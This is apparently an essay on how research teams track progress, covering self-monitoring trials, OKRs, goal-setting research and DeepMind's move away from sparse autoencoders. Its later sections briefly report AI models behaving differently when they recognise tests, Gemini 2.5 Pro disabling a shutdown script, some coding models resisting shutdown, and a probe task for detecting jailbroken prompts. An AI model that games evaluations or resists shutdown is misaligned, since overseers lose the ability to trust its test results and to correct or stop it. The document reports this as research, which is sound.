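| In private, but reported to someone | 0.47 | 68% |
| In public | 0.55 | 71% |
| Without writing it down | 0.29 | 61% |
| Writing it down | 0.43 | 67% |

A log that nobody else reads looks considerably less useful than one that goes to a supervisor. However, the table compares different sets of trials, which also differed in other ways. For instance, the trials that asked for reports may have offered more feedback, which independently increased the effect. Harkin and colleagues say researchers still need to compare reported and unreported monitoring directly.

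Participants mostly improved whatever they tracked. Those who tracked a behaviour, such as how much they snacked, changed it a lot (an effect of 0.79), but the effect on outcomes such as weight was only 0.14 and could easily have been zero. Those who tracked an outcome improved it (0.62), with little reliable change in any particular behaviour.

This is the result I would expect to matter most for research teams if it carries over.

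A team that logs hours and completed runs will tend to put in more hours and complete more runs, as the pair whose probe project stalled did. Researchers have no measure of their outcome as direct as a dieter's scale. The pair's nearest substitute would be to test the probe regularly on a kind of deception it was not trained on.

Monitoring can backfire. In one trial that Harkin and colleagues describe, people who used a meter to monitor their sun exposure spent more time in the sun and got worse sunburn than people without one. The readings may have reassured them, as a long list of finished experiments could reassure a research team.

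One way to avoid this is to decide beforehand which reading calls for action. The same review cites a study in which people who had lost weight and kept it off tended to have a fixed limit, such as a gain of ten pounds, at which they would act. The one-third threshold in the empty-weeks example serves the same purpose. This evidence is only correlational, and people who set limits may be more disciplined in general.

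In the trials, setting goals, planning actions and getting immediate feedback all increased the effect of monitoring, but prompting people to review their goals made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against a researcher's weekly review, because researchers often discover halfway through a project that they should have been pursuing a different goal, while someone with high blood pressure rarely does.

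Only one of the 138 studies was about something other than health, and it asked people to monitor how they spent their time. An AI safety team could not supply the missing evidence by experimenting on itself, because it would have too few people. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.40, and about 430 for an effect size of 0.19. A training programme might find enough people by pooling participants from several years, but it would also need a measure of research progress that participants couldn't inflate through their own reports.

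### Small wins and setbacks

Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer studied people whose work was closer to research. They asked 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies to fill in a short diary form at the end of each working day. Participants rated their mood, motivation and work, and described one event that stood out that day. The companies were in high technology, chemicals and consumer products, and many of the teams were developing new products. The projects lasted 19 weeks on average, according to Business Digest (2012), and participants wrote nearly 12,000 diary entries.

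*The Worth of Small Wins* (Amabile and Kramer, 2019) compares the days when people felt best with the days when they felt worst. People reported progress on 76% of their best days and, according to Business Digest, setbacks on 13%. On the worst days, setbacks were the most important kind of event. Most of the progress came in small steps. One programmer was delighted to have fixed a bug after nearly a week, and noted that the three colleagues who would have cared were all out that day. Nearly 28% of small events strongly affected how people felt about their work, and setbacks had two to three times the effect of progress.

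Amabile and Kramer draw a causal conclusion from this. In a book passage reprinted in Time's *The Best Way to Motivate People*, they call helping people make progress "the most effective way for managers to influence inner work life", their term for emotions, motivation and perceptions at work. But they did not assign some teams to make progress and others to get stuck. Each person both rated and described their own day, so someone in a good mood may have remembered the part that went well. Progress probably does cheer people up, but we can't tell from the diaries how much of the correlation this explains.

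Amabile and Kramer have somewhat better evidence for a separate claim, that good moods make people more creative. People were more creative the day after a happy day, even after allowing for their mood on the second day. The timing makes it harder to argue that creativity caused the good mood, but something else could still have caused both, such as a project entering an easier phase. Amabile and Kramer also report that the most successful of the seven companies they studied had the best inner work life, but they acknowledge that seven is too few to draw strong conclusions.

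The study can't show whether keeping a diary helps, because every participant kept one. A feeling of progress also doesn't mean that a project is going well. The probe pair would probably have had a good day when their score rose from 72% to 74%, and several very good days while it climbed to 96% on the wrong test set.

Small wins may also explain why people leave the risky part of a project until last. In the earlier example, where the two steps have 40% and 90% chances of success, the order doesn't change the expected number of setbacks. But doing the safer step first gives an average of 1.26 successful weeks, compared with 0.76 for doing the riskier step first. The extra half a week of success is the work that doing the riskier step first would have saved.

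The best leaders in the study treated setbacks matter-of-factly and asked what people could learn from them, Amabile and Kramer report.

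## OKRs at Google and the Sanger Institute

Objectives and key results (OKRs) pair a goal in words with a few measurable results. Teams set them expecting that some will fail. A team scores itself at the end of the period, and at Google, 0.7 out of 1 on an ambitious set of goals is a good score.

### From Intel to Google

The OKR system comes from the chip maker Intel and its chief executive Andy Grove. Google's public guide, *Set goals with OKRs*, explains it with two questions from a management book by Grove: where do I want to go, and how will I pace myself to see if I am getting there? Intel was moving from memory to microprocessors at the time, and its managers needed to tell everyone which work now came first. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to OKRs*, someone who worked at Intel remembers writing new OKRs every quarter and being able to read Grove's. John Doerr, who learned the method from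 Grove and later invested in Google, introduced it to Google's leaders around 2000.

Google starts with three to five objectives, each with about three key results. A key result should describe an outcome, not an activity. What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook* reprints some of the company's internal guidance and gives the example of a team responsible for Colossus, a Google storage system. "Assess Colossus latency" is a bad key result, while publishing latency measurements from six Colossus sites by March 7 is a good one. This example suits researchers better than most of the others in the playbook, such as increasing sign-ups by 25%, because the team would succeed whether the measurements turned out well or badly.

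At the end of the quarter, the team grades each key result from 0 to 1. If the team planned six features and launched three, that key result gets 0.5. Some key results can only score 0 or 1. The objective's grade is a rough average of these scores, sometimes with more weight on the important key results. The whole company can see the OKRs, and the person responsible for each company-level OKR explains its grade at a quarterly meeting.

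Google expects these grades to average 0.6 to 0.7 for "aspirational" OKRs, where the team doesn't yet know how to reach the objective. A team that always scores 1.0 on them has probably picked goals it already knew it could reach. "Committed" OKRs should score 1.0, and the team should hold a postmortem if it misses one. For an AI safety team, a promise to finish testing a model before its release is a committed OKR, while inventing a better test is an aspirational one, and release plans shouldn't depend on it.

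O'Reilly's *An Extremely Short History of OKRs* gives another rule of thumb, which is to choose key results that the team is 5 out of 10 confident of reaching. This fits with an average score of 0.7 only if missed key results earn partial credit. If half the key results succeed and the other half score 0.4, the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Product teams often get partial credit, since three features out of six are still worth having. A yes-or-no experiment usually doesn't offer it, so a research team with equally hard goals should expect an average closer to 0.5.

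Some teams also do a weekly confidence check, in which they update how likely they think they are, out of ten, to achieve each key result. This number should fall when nothing happens. Suppose a key result has a 50% chance of success at the start of a twelve-week quarter and, if it succeeds, is equally likely to do so in any week. After six weeks without success, the chance is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one in three. After nine weeks it is one in five. A team that still reports 5 out of 10 at that point should be able to show progress that justifies it. If it can't, the project may have stalled, and the supervisor has found out three weeks before the grades come in. The check is much less useful for detecting drift, because a team can become very confident of reaching a key result that no longer matters.

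Google gives conflicting advice about hopeless objectives. The public guide suggests that teams revisit their OKRs during the quarter and abandon objectives that clearly won't happen. The playbook says that dropping an aspirational OKR for lack of progress is a mistake, because it hides persistent issues such as a shortage of people or a misunderstanding of the problem. Teams should instead carry such objectives forward until they complete them. In research, that could keep a dead project on the list for years. A team can avoid both problems by dropping the work and writing down why.

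The guide also says that OKRs are not performance evaluations, though they can summarise what somebody has worked on. Many users go further and keep the grades out of pay decisions. If a bonus depends on the grade, the easiest way to earn it is to choose easier key results, and then a grade of 0.7 no longer means much. A manager who looks at the grades before deciding on a promotion creates some of the same pressure, whatever the official policy.

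### The Sanger Institute's pilot

The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics research centre, began trialling OKRs in 2021 because its planning was inconsistent. *OKRs* (2021), a post by Allen Swann on the institute's blog, describes plans that ranged from very long lists to complicated charts with no clear link to the institute's strategy. Managers often relied on what individuals happened to know about the top-level plans.

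Five teams from the institute's operations, such as software development and health and safety, volunteered for a three-month pilot. No scientific teams took part. The chief operating officer set his own objectives first, as a reference for everyone else. Each team then held a workshop to review the previous quarter and agree on goals for the next one, and showed those goals to the other groups they would affect.

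Teams found it harder than expected to write good key results, such as one that measured whether a policy for managing stock was working. People also disagreed about priorities in the workshops, and the final list often looked very different from the manager's first plan. The pilot got the software team to commit to responding to support requests faster, which the team had been saying for some time it should do but had never made a top priority.

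Occasionally a team's goals surprised another group, and the two had to discuss their priorities. Swann reports that they settled every such conflict amicably. These conflicts might otherwise have emerged halfway through the quarter, when one team asked another for help it hadn't planned to give.

Swann was writing before any of the five teams had graded a key result, so all the benefits he reports came from writing goals down, arguing about them and showing them to other people. A research group could get most of these benefits by circulating a one-page draft of its goals, without adopting the rest of the system.

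Swann wasn't sure whether OKRs would work for scientists. He thought rigid objectives were unlikely to help people who need to change direction as they make discoveries, but that ambitious targets might, even if scientists later had to adapt or abandon them. Some research companies do use OKRs. In its guide *Objectives and Key Results (OKRs)*, the biotech company NewLimit asks for two to four key results that unambiguously define success or failure.

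Matt Jukes, who has worked on digital products at the BBC and elsewhere in public service, went from advocating OKRs to doubting them in about five years. He writes on his blog, Digital by Default, that the teams he has supported rarely had the baseline data they needed to set a sensible target. They could count user interviews, but nobody knew how many it would take to learn something, so the count meant nothing. He has seen OKRs work for established products with mature measurements, but not for early-stage projects. Most research looks much more like an early-stage project. One reader replied that a key result can also be a plain yes or no, such as "We will know the answer to X".

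### Why specific, hard goals raise performance

Google's guide cites research on goal setting to justify its ambitious goals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham did the most to build this field, and their main finding is that people given a specific, challenging goal perform better than people told to do their best. Even their critics accept this finding. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes the evidence for it as clear across hundreds of experiments and dozens of tasks on four continents.

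People with a specific goal know what to pay attention to. A hard goal creates a gap between what they are producing and what they want to produce, which makes them work harder and persist longer. Locke and Latham say that performance keeps rising with the difficulty of the goal as long as the person is committed to it, is able to reach it and has no conflicting goals.

Research often fails the second condition. Someone packing boxes can usually pack more by trying harder, but a researcher who doesn't know how to detect deception in an AI model needs a new method, and trying harder at the old one may not produce it. In a 1987 review of earlier studies, Wood, Mento and Locke found that specific, hard goals help much more on simple tasks than on complex ones.

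It isn't clear that this holds for teams. A 2011 review by Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, summarised in Elegant Hack's *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, found that specific, hard goals also improve group performance, and that task complexity made no significant difference. The two reviews don't necessarily conflict, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when there are few studies of complex tasks. In any case, the complex tasks in these experiments tend to be things like simulations that students can learn in an afternoon. Research is harder, and researchers don't know whether the task is possible.

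### The dispute over side effects

Ordóñez and colleagues compare goal setting to a prescription drug that managers hand out as if it were over-the-counter. Their best evidence comes from experiments. In one by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal of correcting either grammar or content.

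In another experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma gave some participants a specific, challenging goal and let them report their own results. These participants were more likely than people without such a goal to overstate their performance, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal. Gilliland and Landis gave people who were choosing stocks one goal for quantity and one for quality. When both were hard, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal, which was easier to measure.

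Evidence about short deadlines also supports the critics. Companies that frequently issued quarterly earnings guidance were more likely to meet analysts' expectations than those that issued it less often, but they invested less in research and development. This is only a correlation, and companies that do little research may find their earnings easier to predict. Still, it is a reason for a research team to be careful with a quarterly cycle.

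"Goals Gone Wild" also describes several companies whose goals led to harm. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car, the Pinto, that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the Pinto could catch fire when another car hit it. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car mechanics a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they began charging customers for repairs they didn't need. Google's guide also mentions Sears, but as a company where OKRs improved both sales and individual performance.

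Locke and Latham replied with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* Their main complaint, according to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, was that the critics relied too much on anecdotes. They advised the critics to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". They wrote of the experiment on misreporting, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. An earlier article of theirs lists ten pitfalls and suggests remedies, such as control systems to catch people who cheat.

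In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics agree that anecdotes can't prove causation. They also agree that the misreporting result isn't typical, which they attribute to how few experiments on goals give participants a chance to cheat. They doubt that the remedies work, since most are untested.

Locke and Latham are right about the anecdotes. Plenty of companies set tight targets without producing a dangerous car, and nobody has counted how often each outcome happens. But the critics have the stronger argument about misreporting, because an experiment that makes cheating impossible can't show that goals don't encourage it. The critics expect goals to do the most harm where people depend on each other's work, monitoring is difficult and cheating is possible, which describes a research team quite well. A researcher can often meet a target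 without lying, by rerunning the test with a different random seed and reporting the better score.

### Learning goals

Locke and Latham recommend learning goals for complex work, and their critics agree, at least in principle. A learning goal is to find something out or master a method, rather than to reach a set level of output. The critics suggest such goals for complex, changing environments in a list of questions for managers, but warn that it can be hard to tell when a task is complex enough.

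*Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) recommends a specific, challenging learning goal when people mainly lack knowledge or skill, and a performance goal, which is a target for the result, when they already know what to do and mainly need to put in more effort. When people are still learning a task, a performance goal draws their attention to the result before they have found a good way of producing it. In Kanfer and Ackerman's air traffic control simulation, for example, a performance goal interfered with learning the job.

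*Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004) directly compared types of goal in a complex business simulation. People with a specific learning goal performed better than those with either a performance goal or a vague goal. Psychologists also use "learning goal" in a slightly different sense, for the wish to master a task rather than to look clever. *Performance Effects of Motivational State* (Utman, 1997) combined experiments on that kind of goal and found that it led to better performance too, but that result gives little guidance on how a team should write its goals.

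These results come from people working alone. Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues (2013), in *Goal setting in teams*, tested the same idea on 80 teams of four students and got the opposite result. The teams played a military simulation where they had to keep enemy forces out of a restricted area while letting friendly forces through. Each player guarded one quarter of the area, but teammates could share information and help defend each other's quarters.

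After 90 minutes of training, each team received one of three goals. Some had to reach attack and defence scores that only the top 20 to 25% of earlier teams had achieved. Some were told to do their best to learn the task. The rest had a specific learning goal, a list of six things to learn, such as how to tell enemy forces apart and how to trade speed against accuracy.

The teams with the list did worst, scoring about three quarters of a standard deviation below the teams told to do their best to learn and a little over half a standard deviation below the teams with target scores. (These figures are converted from the study's regression coefficients, 0.34 and 0.26, assuming equal group sizes.) For comparison, the main effect in the 138 trials of monitoring progress was 0.40 standard deviations. The list hurt performance more among the half of the teams that played a harder version, with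 more forces, unequal workloads and some enemies they hadn't seen in training.

Nahrgang and colleagues attribute most of this to coordination. In the harder version, players with the list shared less information and helped each other less. Each seems to have concentrated on learning the six items and paid less attention to what teammates needed. The study had only about 13 teams for each combination of goal and difficulty, but a research team should take it seriously because researchers also rely on colleagues to mention things that aren't on anybody's list.

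An important difference from research is that the students' learning was only useful if it raised their score within the same session, whereas what a research team learns is its product. The students also had no way to find out that the game wasn't worth playing and stop, and one of the main purposes of a research team's goals is to help it do this with its own projects.

### A lie detector that scores 0.5

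A hypothetical team wants to know whether a lie detector trained on one AI model works on others. After a model answers a question, the detector sends it a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to predict whether the first answer was a lie. This lets it run on any model without changes. The team sets four key results for the quarter.

| Key result | What happened | Score |
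|---|---|---|
| Collect 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers from model A | Collected all 2,000 | 1.0 |
| Raise the share of model A's lies that the detector catches from 60% to 90% | Reached 81% | 0.7 |
| Collect the same kind of answers from ten other models | Finished three models | 0.3 |
| Show that the detector catches 80% of the lies from those ten models, without retraining | Didn't run the test | 0 |

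The team wanted to know whether the detector works on other models, and only the last key result tests that. The average across all the key results is 0.5, which is a little below Google's range and looks respectable for a hard research project. If the team had scored 1.0 on each of the first three, the average would have been 0.75, above Google's range, and the team still wouldn't know whether the detector works on any model except A.

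By the playbook's test, key results are badly chosen if a team could score 1.0 on all of them and still miss the objective. This set passes because a team can't score 1.0 on the fourth without answering the question. But nobody expects ambitious OKRs to score 1.0 on every key result, and when the scores are averaged, extra data from model A can make up for a missing answer.

The team would also have scored 0 on the fourth key result if it had run the test and found that the detector caught none of the other models' lies. The score therefore doesn't show whether a team ruled out an idea or never tested it. The team could have run at least part of the test, since it already had answers from three other models. It probably kept improving the detector on model A because that raised a score every week.

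If the team instead writes the same project as a set of learning goals, it scores 1 for each question it can answer with the evidence it agreed on, whether the answer is yes or no, and it doesn't average the scores.

| Due | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Does the detector judge at least 60 out of 100 answers from model B correctly? | Test models C and D before trying to improve it |
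| Week 4 | Does it reach 60 out of 100 on any of models B, C and D? | End the project and publish the negative result |
| Week 8 | Where it works, does it beat simply asking the model whether it lied? | Stop developing it and recommend the simpler method |
| Week 12 | Can the team predict which of five new models it will work on? | Decide whether the reason is worth another quarter |

If the team finds in week four that the detector doesn't transfer, it can end the project with eight weeks left in the quarter. The dates also follow the playbook's advice that a team whose key results all fall on the last day of the quarter probably doesn't have a real plan.

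A hundred answers per model, half of them lies, are enough for this decision. A detector that guesses at random would get at least 60 right about 3% of the time, while one that is right 70% of the time would score below 60 about 1% of the time. With three models, a detector that guesses has about an 8% chance of passing on at least one, so if the detector passes on only one model, the team should repeat that test on new answers. The team should first check that the detector still works on new answers from model A and that the other models really were lying. Otherwise a low score might only mean that something was wrong with the test.

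Suppose the detector gets 58 right on model B and does worse on C and D. Participants in the misreporting experiment were most likely to overstate their results after near misses like this. Someone will notice that three of the lies were ambiguous and suggest leaving them out. The team can guard against this by deciding in week one which answers it will exclude and asking a colleague from another project to do the scoring.

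The result from the student teams is a reason to keep the list short and shared, instead of giving each person their own question, and to leave time in the weekly meeting for findings that don't answer any of the four. If somebody notices that model C gives strange replies even when they are truthful, the others should hear about it that week.

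## How DeepMind's interpretability team dropped a research line

Early in 2025, Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced it was cutting back the research that had taken up most of its previous year. The team had published an update during the work and later explained what it thought had gone wrong, whereas most teams drop projects quietly. Outsiders can therefore compare what the team tracked with what it eventually found.

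### What the team tracked in 2024

The team studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method for splitting a language model's internal activity into features that people can read. As a model processes text, it produces lists of several thousand numbers, and each number is usually involved in many unrelated concepts. An SAE approximates each list, x, as a weighted sum of dictionary entries, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. The dictionary may have 16,000 to a million entries, but almost all the weights are zero at any one point in the text. Researchers hoped that each entry, which they call a latent, would match one concept.

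Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. They scored SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction instead. Sparsity is the number of latents active at once, and fewer is better because a short list is easier to read. Reconstruction is how closely the weighted sum matches the original numbers. Researchers often measured it by putting the sum back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicted text. A new design counted as an improvement if it reconstructed better with the same number of active latents.

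In a progress update in April 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Much of the update is about training SAEs better. The team had tested a training technique from Anthropic, found that it did worse than the existing one, and made it competitive by changing it slightly. The team also mentioned a forthcoming design that seemed moderately better. It tried to say how confident it was in each result and expected to be wrong about some of them.

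This was careful reporting, but both goals were about the method itself. The team could meet them without learning whether SAEs were useful for anything, and no result would have counted as a failure. In the update's one practical comparison, the team used SAEs to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity. SAEs helped in some cases but not others, and the team left the question for later.

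The scores kept improving, and the team published two new designs by the end of July. But Nanda later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. He called the scores "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he couldn't tell whether raising them was helping.

### A test on unfamiliar jailbreaks

The team started to learn more when it asked what people could do with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious problems, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that SAEs might do better than other methods.

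Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the result in the team's 2025 update. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when the prompt included a jailbreak, text that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE version computed the same kind of weighted sum from just a few latents.

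The team expected linear probes to do at least as well as SAEs on familiar kinds of prompts, but thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that can use thousands of numbers has many chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and using only a few meaningful SAE latents should reduce them.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, with another 1,014 for validation. The unfamiliar set had 3,850 prompts from different sources. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and the team kept two others for the unfamiliar set. The team also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. In the unfamiliar set, it used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat the request in capitals.

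The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

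The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, more than 20 times as much. The problem was easy to miss partly because a reconstruction can look nearly complete while leaving out information that only matters when conditions change, as they usually do in safety work.

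SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, which a probe could have exploited. The team cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues found these results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also considered other researchers' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget dangerous knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat baselines. The team therefore "deprioritised" SAE research without giving up on the method, and said it might return to it if, for example, there were significant progress on some of the method's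 core problems.

### The same test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison at about the same time in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, though it isn't fully independent evidence because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and compared SAE probes with five standard methods.

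For each dataset, they picked whichever standard method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and picked again. If SAEs were a useful addition, the test scores should have risen. Choosing methods by their test scores would have made SAEs look better than they were, because a longer list of options is more likely to include one that scores well by chance.

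With plenty of good data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions where they expected SAEs to do better. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the examples, or tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training data. SAEs had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French sentences.

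How good SAEs looked depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last word or word fragment of each prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat them on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the end of the prompt. When the baselines could also use the whole prompt, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to build a good baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. Their negative result is more convincing for that reason, since researchers who want a method to succeed have little reason to strengthen the baselines it is compared with.

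Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence that the scores the field had been improving did not predict usefulness well, at least for probing.

### How late the test came

| Date | What happened |
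|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers describe linear probes |
| 2023 | Nanda and others publish a method for probing with only a few neurons |
| October 2023 | Anthropic publishes an influential paper on SAEs for language models |
| April 2024 | DeepMind's team gives scaling and basic science as its main SAE goals |
| May to July 2024 | Five new SAE designs appear, two of them from DeepMind's team |
| September 2024 | A study finds SAE latents worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographic facts |
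| October 2024 | Anthropic reports that SAE probes slightly beat a baseline on one dataset |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues publish their results on 113 datasets |
| Early 2025 | DeepMind's team deprioritises SAEs |

The gap between the scores and usefulness therefore stayed largely hidden for about 16 months after the first paper, and for ten months after the team's April update. By that update, the team could have run a simple version of the test by picking ten concepts and checking whether a few latents detected them as well as a linear probe did. The team had SAEs, linear probes were eight years old, and the 2023 method only had to be applied to latents instead of neurons.

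A single bad result in April 2024 would have shown little about the method's prospects, because the method was new and the team could reasonably have expected it to improve. Repeating the same comparison for every new design would have been more useful. Seven of the eight designs in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison were public by the end of July 2024. If the team had charted both reconstruction and probing results, it would probably have seen clear improvement only in reconstruction, about six months before the study came out.

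Some of the delay was unavoidable. Detecting disguised harmful intent takes a fairly capable chat model, and both studies relied on SAEs that the team had trained and released in 2024. Researchers could probably have tested the simpler questions in the 113 datasets, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, earlier.

One commenter on the team's later account, who had left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But the team couldn't have predicted from general scepticism which uses of SAEs would fail, and some uses have succeeded.

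### The rules the team adopted

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says the team made "significant tactical errors" on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and would have moved much faster if it had measured its progress on practical tasks. The paper also sets out four working rules.

First, each project should have a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to handling very capable AI safely. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. The team can notice drift by comparing its latest results with this goal rather than with its current method. A goal like "scale SAEs" wouldn't reveal drift, because any work on SAEs would appear to serve it.

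A North Star usually concerns future models, so the team also needs a proxy task that it can test today. To judge a proposed task, researchers ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. Reconstruction fails this test because the team couldn't say what a lower but still imperfect reconstruction error would allow anyone to do. A good proxy task exposes a stall because its score can stay flat while everything else the team measures improves.

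The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released in 2025. The rate of misbehaviour in these tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one saying it was in a test and the other saying it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

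The 0% score would have looked like a major success in a status report. The 8% figure needs some caution too, because the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. DeepMind's team doesn't think it did, but recommends checking.

A proxy task can be much smaller than this. For a project that aims to explain something, it is enough to predict that a particular change to the prompt will stop a behaviour. The team asks that such predictions not be purely about interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a latent seems to represent test awareness is weaker evidence than showing that changing the model's activity changes its behaviour.

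The third rule is to limit the time spent on exploration. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a set period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks, but should stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once and should then move on.

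The extension makes the rule less harsh on slow projects. With the numbers from the empty-weeks example, the rule would end 41% of live projects instead of 64%.

A time box alone probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with SAEs, because they showed plenty of early promise, including latents that people could interpret and a method that still worked on larger models. The team also needed to have a task that SAEs could fail by the end of the two weeks.

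The fourth rule is to try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In one test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the problems, it always complied, and the team avoided weeks of studying Gemini's internal activity. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

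Trying simple methods early also shows how much a better method could improve on them. If the team had trained the linear probe first, it would have known from the start that any other method had to beat a score of 0.999.

### What a strong baseline proves

With that score, no method could have beaten the linear probe by more than 0.001, so the jailbreak test could show that SAEs were worse or about as good, but not that they were meaningfully better. The team partly addressed this limitation by deciding in advance that it would be encouraging if SAEs came close to the probe in a different way. Kantamneni and colleagues tested harder conditions, which left more room for SAEs to outperform probes.

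A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' post argued that even a perfect SAE could lose these comparisons if the model has no single internal feature for the concept being tested, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another. A linear probe could still make a decent guess by combining thousands of activations that each relate weakly to the concept, but an SAE probe with a limited number of latents couldn't. The commenter also objected that the study tested every dataset at the same layer, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage.

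Smith and colleagues had developed similar doubts about their own test. Looking back, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They also found it hard to know how far to generalise from any one task, since a success might be a special case and a failure might mean the task was poorly chosen.

The commenter's objection is a good reason not to drop a method after one unfavorable comparison, but a much weaker one after a long series of them, and the team based its decision on several projects. Testing SAEs on different tasks also showed the team where they are useful, which a single overall verdict would have missed. SAEs work well when researchers don't know what they are looking for. For instance, researchers have used them to find internal features that represent whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers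 already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods usually work better.

### Whether proxy tasks crowd out understanding

Other critics worry that researchers who need a task to justify their work will stop exploring without a practical goal. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replies to DeepMind's team with the example of Galileo. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary after he showed them that his improved telescope could reveal ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, where nobody had any practical reason to look, and found moons orbiting Jupiter. If he had measured his progress by how early he could spot ships, he might have kept improving the telescope for that purpose instead.

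One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long wondered whether the Earth goes around the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the post. The corrected story is closer to how DeepMind's team recommends exploring: start somewhere likely to be important, then look for evidence that could confirm the idea. But Galileo still couldn't have named his discovery in advance, and a goal tied to practical benefits would have steered him away from it.

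DeepMind's team describes a project, supervised by researchers at Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored it for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then turned it into a task. A two-week time box with one extension might have ended the project before they found the pattern. The team accepts that starting with proxy tasks might have produced nothing. It replies that these researchers have unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find, and that most of its readers lack these advantages.

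In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues instead that researchers can measure understanding directly. They can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. They can also disable everything outside the part that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour survives. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, reports that newer methods can explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen components. A 2022 explanation of a behaviour of similar complexity needed more than two dozen much larger ones. However, the newer explanations are of models trained specially to be simple.

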